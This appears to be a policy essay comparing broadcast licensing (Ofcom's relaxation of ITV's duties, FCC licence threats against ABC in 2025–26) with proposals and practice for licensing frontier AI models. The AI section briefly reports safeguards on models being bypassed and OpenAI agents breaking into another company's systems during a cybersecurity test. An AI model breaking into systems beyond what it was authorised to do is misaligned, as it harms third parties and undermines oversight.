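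The value of ITV's licences fell mostly because of digital television. Analogue broadcasting had room for only a handful of national channels, so advertisers who wanted a mass audience had to buy airtime from ITV. By 2008, 87 per cent of main television sets could receive many more channels. ITV's licences still gave it reserved space on the digital transmitters and a place near the top of the on-screen programme guide, but these were worth much less than a near-monopoly.

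ITV argued that its duties would start to cost more than its privileges were worth during 2009. Ofcom (2008) expected this to happen in 2011, with the gap reaching £75 million a year by 2013. Ofcom also estimated how much relaxing the duties would save ITV, and in January 2009 it adopted most of the cuts it had proposed.

| Duty | Before | After | Estimated saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional news | 5 hours 20 minutes a week | 4 hours | £40 million, including mergers of regional newsrooms |
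| Other regional programmes, England | 30 minutes a week | 15 minutes | £4 million |
| Other programmes for Wales | 3 hours a week | 1 hour 30 minutes | £2 million |
| National current affairs | 90 minutes a week | 50 minutes | £3 million |
| Network programmes made outside London | 50 per cent | 35 per cent | £5 million |

The savings come to £54 million, which would still have left ITV more than £20 million short in 2013. Ofcom refused to lower the quota for original British programmes, which it considered the core of ITV's contribution. It had less control over regional news, the most expensive duty. ITV said it would cut £40 million from the regional budget whatever Ofcom decided, and Ofcom, unlike the CRTC in Canada, could set minimum hours but not minimum spending.

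Viewers may have valued the public service duties more than these decisions suggest. In a survey for Ofcom, about three-quarters of people said they would pay for public service programmes on ITV, Channel 4 and Five, and the average amount was around £3.50 a month. The programmes cost the equivalent of £1.20 per household. People often promise more in surveys than they would pay, and the BBC's own research found that support dropped sharply once people saw the price. Even if viewers would have paid that much, ITV had no way to collect the money. The worth of a licence to its holder limits what a regulator can demand, however much the public values the service.

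ITV also told Ofcom that if it did not get what it wanted, it might have to give up its licences and broadcast on digital capacity it already owned. It estimated that it would lose only 5.5 per cent of homes by doing so. Ofcom warned in 2009 that an arrangement like this one would invite continuing requests for relief, because a commercial company will always prefer cheaper duties. The Labour government planned to pay independent groups to provide regional news instead, but the coalition that took office in 2010 dropped the plan.

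One company, Teletext, did end its service, which supplied pages of text news and information on ITV and Channel 4. Ofcom had estimated that from about 2010 the licence's duties would cost the company more than its privileges were worth. Ofcom revoked the licence in January 2010. Ofcom's *Licensing of Channel 3 and Channel 5* (2011) records that the regulator did not offer the licence to anyone else, because a replacement was unlikely to be commercially sustainable.

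ITV stayed, and by 2012 the holders of the ITV and Channel 5 licences were telling Ofcom that their privileges had lost much of their value but that they could sustain renewal on similar terms, according to informitv's *Options for future commercial television licences* (2012). Nobody can tell whether ITV would have left in 2009 without the cuts. ITV had good reason to exaggerate the risk that it would leave, but Teletext's departure suggests that Ofcom was right to take that risk seriously.

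### Children's programmes without a quota

ITV's licences required a minimum amount of children's television until the Communications Act 2003 ended such quotas for commercial channels. After that, a broadcaster described its plans in an annual statement and had to consult Ofcom before making a significant change, but it could go ahead even if Ofcom objected. American stations still had a guideline of three hours of children's television a week.

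Spending by the commercial public service channels on new British children's programmes fell from roughly £59 million in 2003 to £3 million in 2013. ITV closed its children's production unit in 2006, and at the end of that year its main channel dropped the weekday afternoon slot for children's programmes that it had run for decades. In its 2008 review, Ofcom acknowledged that it had no legal basis for setting quotas, so it could only welcome voluntary commitments, including one from Five, and rely on the BBC.

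The decline in children's programmes had other causes besides the loss of the quotas. From 2007 Ofcom banned advertisements for food high in fat, salt or sugar from children's programmes, which removed an important source of income. Children were also moving to specialist channels, including two that the BBC launched in 2002, and the recession of 2008 reduced advertising revenue generally. But ITV closed its children's production unit before the food restrictions took effect. Regional news also lost money, yet it kept a quota and its required hours fell by only a quarter. Hours of regional news can't be compared directly with spending on children's programmes, but the contrast makes it likely that a children's quota would have slowed the decline. A quota would also have increased the cost of ITV's licences at a time when the company was threatening to return them.

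The Digital Economy Act 2017 allowed Ofcom to set conditions on children's programmes again. Ofcom asked ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5 for plans to improve their provision instead of imposing quotas. The government separately set up a fund of up to £57 million for programmes for young audiences, which ran from 2019 to 2022 and used public money to pay for some of the programming that the licences no longer secured.

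### Calculating what a licence is worth

Under the Communications Act 2003, Ofcom must advise ministers before each renewal whether the licence holders can contribute to public service broadcasting at a cost that is "commercially sustainable". Ofcom (2021) said it would compare the value of a licence's privileges with the extra cost of its duties. A duty has an extra cost only if the company would otherwise do something cheaper or more profitable.

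For the latest renewal, ITV commissioned the consultancy Mediatique, which estimated that the duties would cost more than the privileges were worth in every year from 2025 to 2034. Ofcom's *Licensing of Channel 3 and Channel 5* (2022) accepted much of the method but excluded about a third of the estimated cost, which came from ITV's inability to broadcast its main channel in the areas of Scotland served by STV, a separate company. Ofcom left this out because measuring it would have meant imagining a completely different ITV network. That change alone reduced ITV's estimated average annual loss by almost 80 per cent.

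Ofcom also excluded the cost of the current affairs quota. ITV had to show 43 hours a year but broadcast almost 150 in 2020, and even Mediatique expected it to exceed the quota without the duty. A condition that ITV already plans to exceed costs the company nothing, but it also adds nothing to the schedule unless those plans change.

After these and other adjustments, Ofcom thought that ITV's licences would be worth holding for most of the decade and that Channel 5's probably would be throughout, but that STV's duties could cost slightly more each year than its privileges were worth. The published version omits the sums in pounds, so outsiders cannot check how close the margins are. The result also depends heavily on the position in the programme guide, which is very hard to price and made up 60 to 80 per cent of the privileges' value in Mediatique's estimates.

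STV nevertheless wanted to continue. It relied on ITV's network programmes, and it told Ofcom that licences with a small net cost could still form part of a successful business. A company may therefore accept a modest loss on its licence to protect the rest of its business, which makes the limit on what a regulator can demand inexact. The regulator also has to estimate that limit from figures the company supplies.

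In her *Letter from DCMS Secretary of State to Ofcom* (2023), Frazer, then culture secretary, declined to block the renewals or change the duties. The new licences run from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2034. Ofcom's *Relicensing of the Channel 3 and Channel 5 licences* (2024) set the price of each at £1,000 a year, rising with inflation, with no percentage of revenue to pay. The 16 ITV licences that attracted bids of about £232 million a year in 1991 therefore cost £16,000 a year between them. They can be worth more than this to ITV and STV, because Ofcom bases the price on what a holder would have to bid to beat a hypothetical newcomer, who would gain less from the licence.

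Parliament also tried to make the privileges worth more. Once detailed rules are in force, the Media Act 2024 will require makers of smart televisions and similar devices to display the public service broadcasters' streaming apps prominently. The Act also limits the benefits of the rules on free-to-air coverage of major sporting events to those broadcasters, and lets them meet more of their duties through their streaming services. Children's programmes remain part of the broadcasters' shared remit, but the Act does not restore ITV's fixed quota for them.

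## The return of licence threats at the FCC, 2025 to 2026

American officials have sometimes got what they wanted from broadcasters without issuing an order or giving reasons, whereas Ofcom published its reasons when it changed what it asked of ITV.

In 1974 committees in Congress pressed the FCC to do something about sex and violence on television. A rule risked violating the ban on censorship, so the agency's chairman, Richard Wiley, met the heads of the three networks and urged them to act on their own. The National Association of Broadcasters then added a family viewing policy to its voluntary code, asking stations, from September 1975, to keep the first hour of the networks' evening schedule and the hour before it suitable for families. CBS moved *All in the Family*, a popular comedy about a bigoted father, to a later time.

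The writers' union and the show's producers sued. In 1976 a federal judge in California, Warren Ferguson, found that Wiley had threatened the industry with regulation and violated the First Amendment. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 1979 because it thought the FCC should consider the complaint first, and in 1983 the FCC cleared itself of wrongdoing.

In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Nixon told aides in a taped conversation that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" and mentioned that it had to renew a television licence. That winter, groups that included some of his supporters challenged the licences of the Post's stations in Miami and Jacksonville. The Post kept both stations, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that defending the licences cost more than a million dollars. The tape shows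 that Nixon hoped the paper would have such trouble, but it does not prove that the White House organised the challenges.

### Why courts rarely rule on a threat

Courts normally review decisions that an agency has already made, so if a network drops a programme after a call from the FCC chairman, there is no decision to review. Writers or performers may lose the most, but they hold no licence. The company that holds the licence has good reason not to sue, because it will soon need the FCC's approval for something else.

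Even a company with a written order may not be able to go straight to court. Federal law sends challenges to most final FCC orders directly to the appeals courts, but if the order came from staff, the company must usually first ask the commissioners to review it, and they can take a long time to answer. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes the difficulty this creates when the alleged punishment is an open-ended proceeding that comes before any final order.

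In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court made such cases somewhat easier to bring. Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, wanted insurers to stop doing business with the NRA, the gun rights group, after a school shooting in 2018. According to the NRA, she privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if it cut its ties with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker and enforce the law, but they may not punish or suppress speech by threatening to use their powers. To decide whether a remark is a threat, judges consider its wording and tone, the official's authority, how the listener understood it, and whether it mentioned consequences.

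Vullo regulated the insurers, not the NRA, so the ruling helps speakers whom officials pressure through a third party. The insurers had also broken the law, but the Court held that this did not excuse a threat made to suppress speech, so a regulator can act unlawfully even when it has a real violation to investigate.

Such claims remained hard to prove after the ruling. A few weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court rejected a suit by people who said that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts, because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to cause them further harm. In 2025 an appeals court held that the NRA could not collect damages from Vullo herself, because the law in 2018 had not made it clear enough that her conduct was illegal.

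### The tools in use since 2025

Brendan Carr became chairman of the FCC in January 2025. Most of the powers he has used are old, and some had almost fallen out of use.

The FCC developed its news distortion policy through rulings on complaints in the late 1960s and never wrote it into its rulebook. A complainant needs evidence from outside the broadcast, such as testimony from an employee, that the station's owner or managers deliberately distorted the news about a significant event. A mistake or a slanted edit is not enough. The FCC has very rarely found a violation, and the typical penalty has been a letter of admonition.

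In late 2024 a conservative group complained that ABC's moderators had distorted a presidential debate. FCC staff dismissed the complaint in January 2025 because it conflicted with the First Amendment and alleged nothing that would break the rules, according to a letter from Commissioner Anna Gomez to Disney that the FCC published in 2026. Carr's FCC revived the complaint within days. It also revived complaints against CBS and NBC, but not one against a Fox station. In November 2025 former commissioners of both parties, including Mark Fowler, who had led the campaign against the fairness doctrine, asked the agency to abolish its news distortion policy, but Carr refused.

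The equal opportunities rule on candidates' airtime outlived the fairness doctrine. If a station lets one candidate appear, rivals for the same office can ask for comparable time, unless the appearance is exempt, such as in a genuine news interview. In 2006 FCC staff applied that exemption to an interview on *The Tonight Show*, a late-night comedy programme. In January 2026 the staff warned broadcasters not to assume that talk shows would qualify. The next month Stephen Colbert, a CBS host, said that network lawyers had told him not to broadcast an interview with a Senate candidate in Texas. CBS said it had only advised him that the candidate's rivals might claim airtime. Colbert put the interview on YouTube, where the rule does not apply.

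The FCC also ordered ABC to ask for a formal ruling on whether *The View*, its daytime talk show, was exempt. AlterNet's *ABC strikes back at Trump's FCC* quotes the network's reply that the order was "unprecedented, beyond the Commission's authority". Carr thought ABC should not have presumed the show was exempt. The rule is clear about what a station must give a candidate, so most of the pressure came from uncertainty over which shows were exempt.

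The FCC had the most leverage over companies that were waiting for it to approve a merger. Skydance Media needed approval to take over the licences of Paramount, the owner of CBS, in a deal worth about $8 billion. The FCC was also considering a complaint that CBS had distorted an interview with Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, by editing one of her answers. Trump had sued CBS over the same interview, and on 1 July 2025 Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle. The FCC approved the merger on 24 July by two votes to one. Skydance had promised to run no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS for at least two years.

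Paramount said that the settlement had nothing to do with the merger, but the promises were plainly connected to it. The FCC would have had great difficulty defending a rule that required every network to employ an ombudsman to look into bias. Skydance, however, had volunteered to appoint one, so it was very unlikely to challenge the condition in court. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* lists Verizon, Nexstar, Charter and AT&T among the other companies that gave up diversity policies to win approval for deals.

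### Jimmy Kimmel's suspension

On 15 September 2025 the ABC late-night comedian Jimmy Kimmel accused Trump's supporters of trying to exploit the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and to show that the suspect was not one of them. Two days later Carr discussed the remarks on a podcast and said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." He said the companies could act on Kimmel or there would be more work for the FCC, as ABC (2026) reminded the agency in a later filing.

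Within hours, Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many of the local stations that carry ABC's programmes, said they would stop airing Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended him. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval to buy Tegna, another group of stations. ABC brought the show back after less than a week, and the two station groups resumed airing it a few days later.

Under the test in *Vullo*, Carr's remark looks very much like a threat. He had power over everyone involved, he named the action he wanted and he mentioned a consequence. Senator Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican, called the episode "dangerous as hell". In June 2026 Justice Neil Gorsuch cited it in an opinion as an example of what could happen to a business out of favour with the White House. Carr's supporters could point out that a local station is free to reject a network programme, a freedom the FCC's 1941 network rules were meant to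 protect. Nexstar and Sinclair may also have disliked the monologue.

### The order to eight ABC stations

On 23 April 2026 Kimmel made a joke about Melania Trump using the word "widow". Four days later she wrote that it was time for ABC to "take a stand", and the president called for Kimmel's dismissal (ACLU 2026). On 28 April FCC staff ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for licence renewal within thirty days, although their licences were due to expire between 2028 and 2031. The stations include those in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and according to NPR they cover six of the country's largest markets.

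The order relied on a rule that lets the FCC call for an early application when it is "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation". The investigation concerned possible race and sex discrimination in Disney's diversity programmes. The day before, Carr had said that Disney appeared to be dividing employees into categories by race and gender.

FCC staff had issued a similar order one day earlier, on 27 April 2026, calling in the licences of a smaller company, Bridge News. Critics missed that order and could find none since 1972, when the FCC acted against WSWG, an AM station in Greenwood, Mississippi.

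Commissioner Gomez (2026), the FCC's only Democrat, called the order the agency's most egregious violation of the First Amendment to date. She also explained that the order was far from closing a station. Each of the eight stations had its own licence, so each case would go through a public comment period, a hearing before an agency judge, a decision by the commissioners and any court appeal. Gomez said that the FCC would bear the burden of proof at every stage, although in a renewal hearing that burden ordinarily falls on the station.

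Sloan (2026) reports in *ABC stations call FCC's early call for license renewal 'unconstitutional'* that the stations applied for renewal on 28 May and called the review "unlawful, arbitrary and unconstitutional". On the same day the FCC (2026) issued a notice reminding all broadcasters of their duty to serve the public interest. The FCC restated the public trustee argument and noted that stations use their frequencies for free, while an auction of former television frequencies raised $19.8 billion in 2017. It also listed the available sanctions, from fines to hearings, and cited the Disney order as an example of early renewal.

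In the notice, the FCC told stations that one word was not enough to describe an issue in their quarterly programme lists, but it did not tell them how much local news they needed or how to avoid Disney's situation. It mentioned the legal ban on censorship only in a footnote.

In July the dispute moved further from hiring. ABC chose not to broadcast an address by President Trump on the 16th, and Carr said the FCC could consider that choice when it decided on the renewals, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

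### The lawsuit and the injunction

ABC and Disney sued in a Washington district court on 18 August. They argued that the review was retaliation for their programmes and that their only alternative was "total capitulation" (Fortune, 2026). According to the case summary and docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Loren AliKhan told the FCC that, while she considered the case, it must notify her on the same day if it ordered a hearing on any of the licences. Both sides would then have to appear in court on the next business day.

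Government lawyers replied that Congress had given the appeals courts sole power to review FCC orders. Carr said outside court that Disney had sued too early and in the wrong place, since the FCC had decided nothing about the licences (Hearn (2026), in *Disney Is Fighting FCC 'At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court'*). The lawyers also said the FCC had called for the applications because it needed more information about discrimination. MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal* quotes their warning that an injunction would "hobble" the investigation.

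At the hearing on 6 October, ABC's lawyer compared the review to a looming execution by guillotine and said it was already affecting editorial decisions weeks before the midterm elections (PBS News' *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech* (2026)). AliKhan let the FCC submit a list of other ways to compel Disney to hand over information. The list bore on the government's explanation, because early renewal is harder to call essential if the FCC could have obtained the same information by demanding documents.

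She ruled on 25 November.

| Question | The FCC's argument | AliKhan's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Could she hear the case? | Only an appeals court could | She refused to dismiss it |
| Had ABC sued too early? | The review had only begun | The review alone was enough to deter an ordinary broadcaster from speaking |
| Why did the FCC act? | To investigate discrimination | ABC was likely to prove retaliation |
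| Should the injunction cover other threats? | ABC should get no injunction | No, because ABC had not said what those threats might be |

The judge wrote that this "is not a close case". She found that Carr had taken Trump's rhetoric "as his marching orders", and that the possible loss of a licence was an "existential" penalty. She accepted that the FCC may enforce the law as it sees fit, but not that it may punish broadcasters for speech it dislikes. Lindsay (2026) reports in *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order* that she considered the evidence of retaliation substantial.

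The last row of the table matters for anyone who wants courts to stop informal pressure. The Associated Press's *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (2026) reports that ABC had asked the judge to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" meant to influence its editorial choices. Judges are reluctant to issue orders that broad because officials could not tell which statements would break them. The injunction therefore stopped the renewal proceedings but did not cover another remark like the one Carr made on the podcast.

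An FCC spokesperson said the part of the decision favouring ABC was wrong on the facts and the law. Two days later Carr told CNBC much the same and said the agency had other remedies. Butts (2026) reported on 30 November, in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*, that the FCC would appeal.

### Enforcement or retaliation

Carr's case begins with the public interest standard, which is still law and which the Supreme Court endorsed in 1943 and again in *Red Lion*. DailyFoxNews' *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Plans Continued Legal Action Against ABC* (2026) reprints his remarks to CNBC that many people had long neglected the standard, and its history since 1981 largely supports him. FCC rules also forbid discrimination in hiring, and the agency had been investigating Disney before the April joke. The House and Senate Republican campaign committees backed the FCC in court. After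 the ruling, the Media Research Center, a conservative group, complained that the decision left open whether ABC was meeting the public interest standard, according to Fondacaro's *Liberal Federal Judge Sneaks in Preliminary Injunction Against FCC* (2026).

Many of the critics who call the review retaliation normally disagree with each other about regulation. The libertarian Cato Institute and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that often favours stronger communications rules, signed the same brief. Former senior FCC officials from both parties also asked Carr to end the review. TechFreedom's *TF Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026) suggested that the FCC could instead bring an ordinary enforcement case if it had evidence of discrimination, and write rules if it wanted to define the public interest more strictly. ABC could have challenged either in court.

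Free Press, a progressive media group, compared ABC's treatment with that of Sinclair, which paid $100,000 in 2025 to settle a race discrimination case brought by another federal agency but did not have its licences called in by the FCC. This is only one comparison, and the allegations against Disney concerned policies across a much larger company. The timing of the order and Carr's comments about programmes are stronger evidence.

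The FCC's explanations also differed. In court, its lawyers said the early renewals were needed for the discrimination inquiry. In public, Carr defended them as a way to make ABC serve the public interest and connected them to ABC's decision about a presidential speech. The two reasons are compatible, because the agency must consider both rule violations and public service at renewal. But a comedian's insult to the president's wife did not make the discrimination inquiry more urgent, and under *Vullo* a genuine inquiry would not excuse retaliation. The evidence made public by November favours ABC's account, although AliKhan has not yet issued a final judgment and an appeals court may disagree with her about whether the case belonged in her court.

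### Why an unlikely threat can work

ABC's stations were very unlikely to lose their licences, but the threat could still be expensive. If a station is worth $500 million and its owner sees a one per cent chance of losing it, avoiding that risk is worth $5 million to the owner, before legal fees. Cancelling one interview would cost the owner almost nothing by comparison.

A licence review creates legal work for the station owner immediately, whatever the result. Berin Szóka, the president of TechFreedom, said in the group's *The FCC's Jawboning Campaign Against ABC Violates the First Amendment* that "the process here is the punishment." The stations stay on the air during a review, so there is no visible penalty, but the owner has to answer questions and cannot be sure how the agency will treat the next controversial programme.

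Large media companies have further reasons to avoid offending the FCC. Lawfare, a legal publication, points out that they need the agency's approval whenever they buy or sell a station, and may want exceptions to the limits on ownership. Their cable, broadband or mobile businesses may also depend on its decisions. An official can delay any of these decisions without mentioning the programme that prompted the delay. Officials can use the same kind of dependence to pressure companies that hold no licence, including AI developers.

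An example in the FCC's May notice shows that a hearing can lead an owner to give up a licence before any ruling. In 2016 the agency ordered a hearing on the licence of KDND, a Sacramento radio station, over a water-drinking contest that had led to a contestant's death. The owner, Entercom, gave up the licence in February 2017, at about the time it announced a merger with CBS Radio that needed FCC approval. KDND's conduct was far worse than a joke, and the hearing was easy to justify. But the merger gave Entercom a reason to surrender the licence whether or not it expected to lose.

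Other broadcasters learn from such cases even when they receive no order themselves. Raskin (2026), a Democratic congressman who asked the FCC to withdraw the Disney order, had warned for more than a year about efforts to intimidate the press. The effect on other broadcasters is extremely difficult to measure, because a programme that a cautious editor never commissions leaves no record. ABC's account of its editorial decisions is useful evidence, but the company needed to show harm to win an injunction.

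Giving in to demands is worthwhile only if they then stop, and for ABC they did not. In December 2024 it settled Trump's defamation suit by agreeing to pay $15 million towards his presidential library and $1 million in legal fees. It then faced the revived complaint about the debate, the dispute over *The View* and the early renewal order. Gomez wrote to Disney, ABC's owner, in May 2026 that "the price always goes up", and the company sued three months later.

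## Proposals and practice in licensing AI models, 2023 to 2026

American AI developers do not hold licences like those of ABC's stations. Yet in the summer of 2026, OpenAI waited for the government's approval before releasing a new model to everyone. Its chief executive had asked Congress in 2023 to make such approval compulsory.

### The licences proposed in 2023 and 2024

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Sam Altman said he would form an agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. The agency would set safety standards with tests for specific dangers, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, saw no need for a new agency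 and wanted the government to regulate risky uses of AI instead.

That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for a law. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body and get a licence from it if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models with high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the quality of its data and report incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict rules on conflicts of interest. Separately from the licence, the senators proposed letting people sue AI companies for harm and placing strict limits on AI products for children.

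The framework left open whether a company would need permission to train a model or only to release it. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of several AI companies, had examined that choice two months earlier in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). A licence to deploy would resemble the approval a drug needs before it can be sold. But they argued that a check at that point might come too late, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during development and nobody can recall the copies of a stolen or published model. A licence to develop would let officials require good security before a model existed. They thought licensing might be justified for the riskiest work, but warned that it could reduce competition and expose the regulator to capture.

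Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who replied to them that July, thought the danger of concentrated power was much greater than they had acknowledged. He argued that if only a few approved companies could build the strongest models, those companies and the governments supervising them would gain enormous power over everyone else. He preferred to regulate what people did with AI. The disagreement depends largely on how much harm someone can do with a model before the law stops them, and on whether outsiders could defend themselves better if they had the same models.

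Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed that developers of the largest projects need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with the regulator continuing to monitor the model afterwards. Before training, officials could judge only the company's plans and precautions, but before deployment they could experiment on the model itself, much as the Food and Drug Administration relies on drug trials. Salvador acknowledged that this was hard to do, because there were no reliable experiments for showing that a model was safe and no agreed definition of safe enough, and because a company might deploy a model without permission.

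*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government went from worrying about AI safety to opposing states that tried to regulate it. Altman also changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Hawley and Blumenthal still introduced a narrower bill in the Senate that year, but Congress did not pass it. As introduced, the bill would have required anyone deploying an advanced system to comply with a Department of Energy testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations.

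### How approval arose without a statute

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework under which federal agencies would assess frontier models for national security risks. The order included a disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

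Ten days later, after researchers had found ways round the models' safeguards, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the department used an "is-informed letter", which notifies a single company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Mills calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, the numerical values that training produces. Export controls are aimed at foreign users, but Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not screen out every foreign user of an online service. The Fable line later returned to the market, and Anthropic released a new version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November.

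OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said he had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which reprints these statements, treats the episode as the point when government approval became normal practice.

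The release of GPT-5.6 fits the definition of de facto licensing, since OpenAI waited for approval that no statute required. OpenAI's reasons for agreeing are less clear. It had just seen officials force a competitor's models off the market, but it also supplied AI services to the Defense Department and had its own reasons to be careful with a powerful model. The twelve-day delay was also minor compared with a dispute with the government.

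In late July the administration was close to completing the framework that Trump had ordered. Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that nobody outside knew how the reviews would work, which models counted as frontier models, or whether companies could really decline to take part. The administration reportedly finished the document in early August but did not publish it, and several senators wrote to ask for details. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

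On 29 September the administration issued another order, along with an accord with the industry. The White House then unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the newsletter Transformer reported (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting the Force commissioned a study of the risks from AI in hacking, biology and loss of control, and told one official to set up a way of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In early December it gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*), which Congress has never required.

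### The argument over the White House system

Under the June order, which sets out the administration's formal position, participation is voluntary and nobody needs a permit. Trump has also continued to oppose regulation in general. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described AI development as a race that America was winning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

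The June controls are easier to defend than the claim that the system is voluntary. The models had dangerous abilities and defective safeguards, and Congress had passed no law designed for that problem. An agency starting from scratch might have needed years to write rules, while the Commerce Department could act in days. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

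The think tank objects that one president now decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, without published rules. The government could favour one company over a rival in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the department's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, so the export controls applied to a firm that the administration already disliked. The think tank also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release.

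Adam Conner, who wrote both this critique and the October article, presents the favouritism and the secret demands as possibilities and does not identify a case of either. The events of June are stronger evidence that the programme was not fully voluntary. An export control is a legal order, and two weeks after the government used one, OpenAI accepted a delay it did not want. Secrecy also makes abuse harder to prove. In the ABC case, the judge could compare the FCC's stated reasons with its chairman's public remarks and the order itself. A developer whose release the White House delayed by telephone would have much less evidence to show a court.

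In 2018 Congress exempted most decisions under export law from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge a federal agency's action as arbitrary. A company restricted under export law can still bring a constitutional claim, but it has fewer grounds to sue than a broadcaster has when the FCC refuses a licence. Conner wants Congress to let a president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the decision.

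### Four bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have tried to write government checks into law. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a statement whose opening Targeted News Service reprints. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and followed it with a full draft. Hashim and colleagues compare these two bills with a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, and call the SAFE AI Act the only bipartisan bill of the three, Maloy being a Republican. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the much more drastic Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September.

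| Bill | What needs permission | Who checks the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | No licence, but a model must pass tests before anyone uses it, even inside the company | Government evaluators based in the company | Block release, order an emergency halt, limit the pace of development |
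| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No licence for models | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building or selling advanced AI, while superintelligence is banned | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Withhold approval; prison for up to 20 years and bans from the industry for 10 |

The first three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Only MONITOR is a licensing law in the strict sense, because a company would need approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the White House's current practice into a statute. Under the SAFE draft, as they describe it, a company would have to meet government standards and the commerce secretary could block a release. The difference matters if the regulator is slow, because a company still waiting for a decision cannot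 release its model under a licensing law, but can if the regulator only has a power to block. The difference is smaller if the government's own evaluators are slow to finish the tests.

The SAFE draft also covers models that a company uses only internally, which a licence for public release does not control. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, cap how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to forbid fully automated AI research. They regard the timetable as the draft's main weakness, because most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

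#### Licensing the checkers

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records that Rep. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill seven weeks later. The bill required developers to publish reports on their models and tell the government about serious incidents, usually within 72 hours. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, gives a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day.

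In that version, the Commerce Department would license private verification organisations, and the largest developers would have to use one. The newsletter Policy Gradients traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. A verifier that did biased or shoddy work could lose its licence, and with it perhaps its whole business. Competition would discourage verifiers from being slow or expensive, but it might also discourage them from being strict, since developers choosing a verifier would have a reason to avoid a tough one. The July bill included a yearly check on verifiers' independence.

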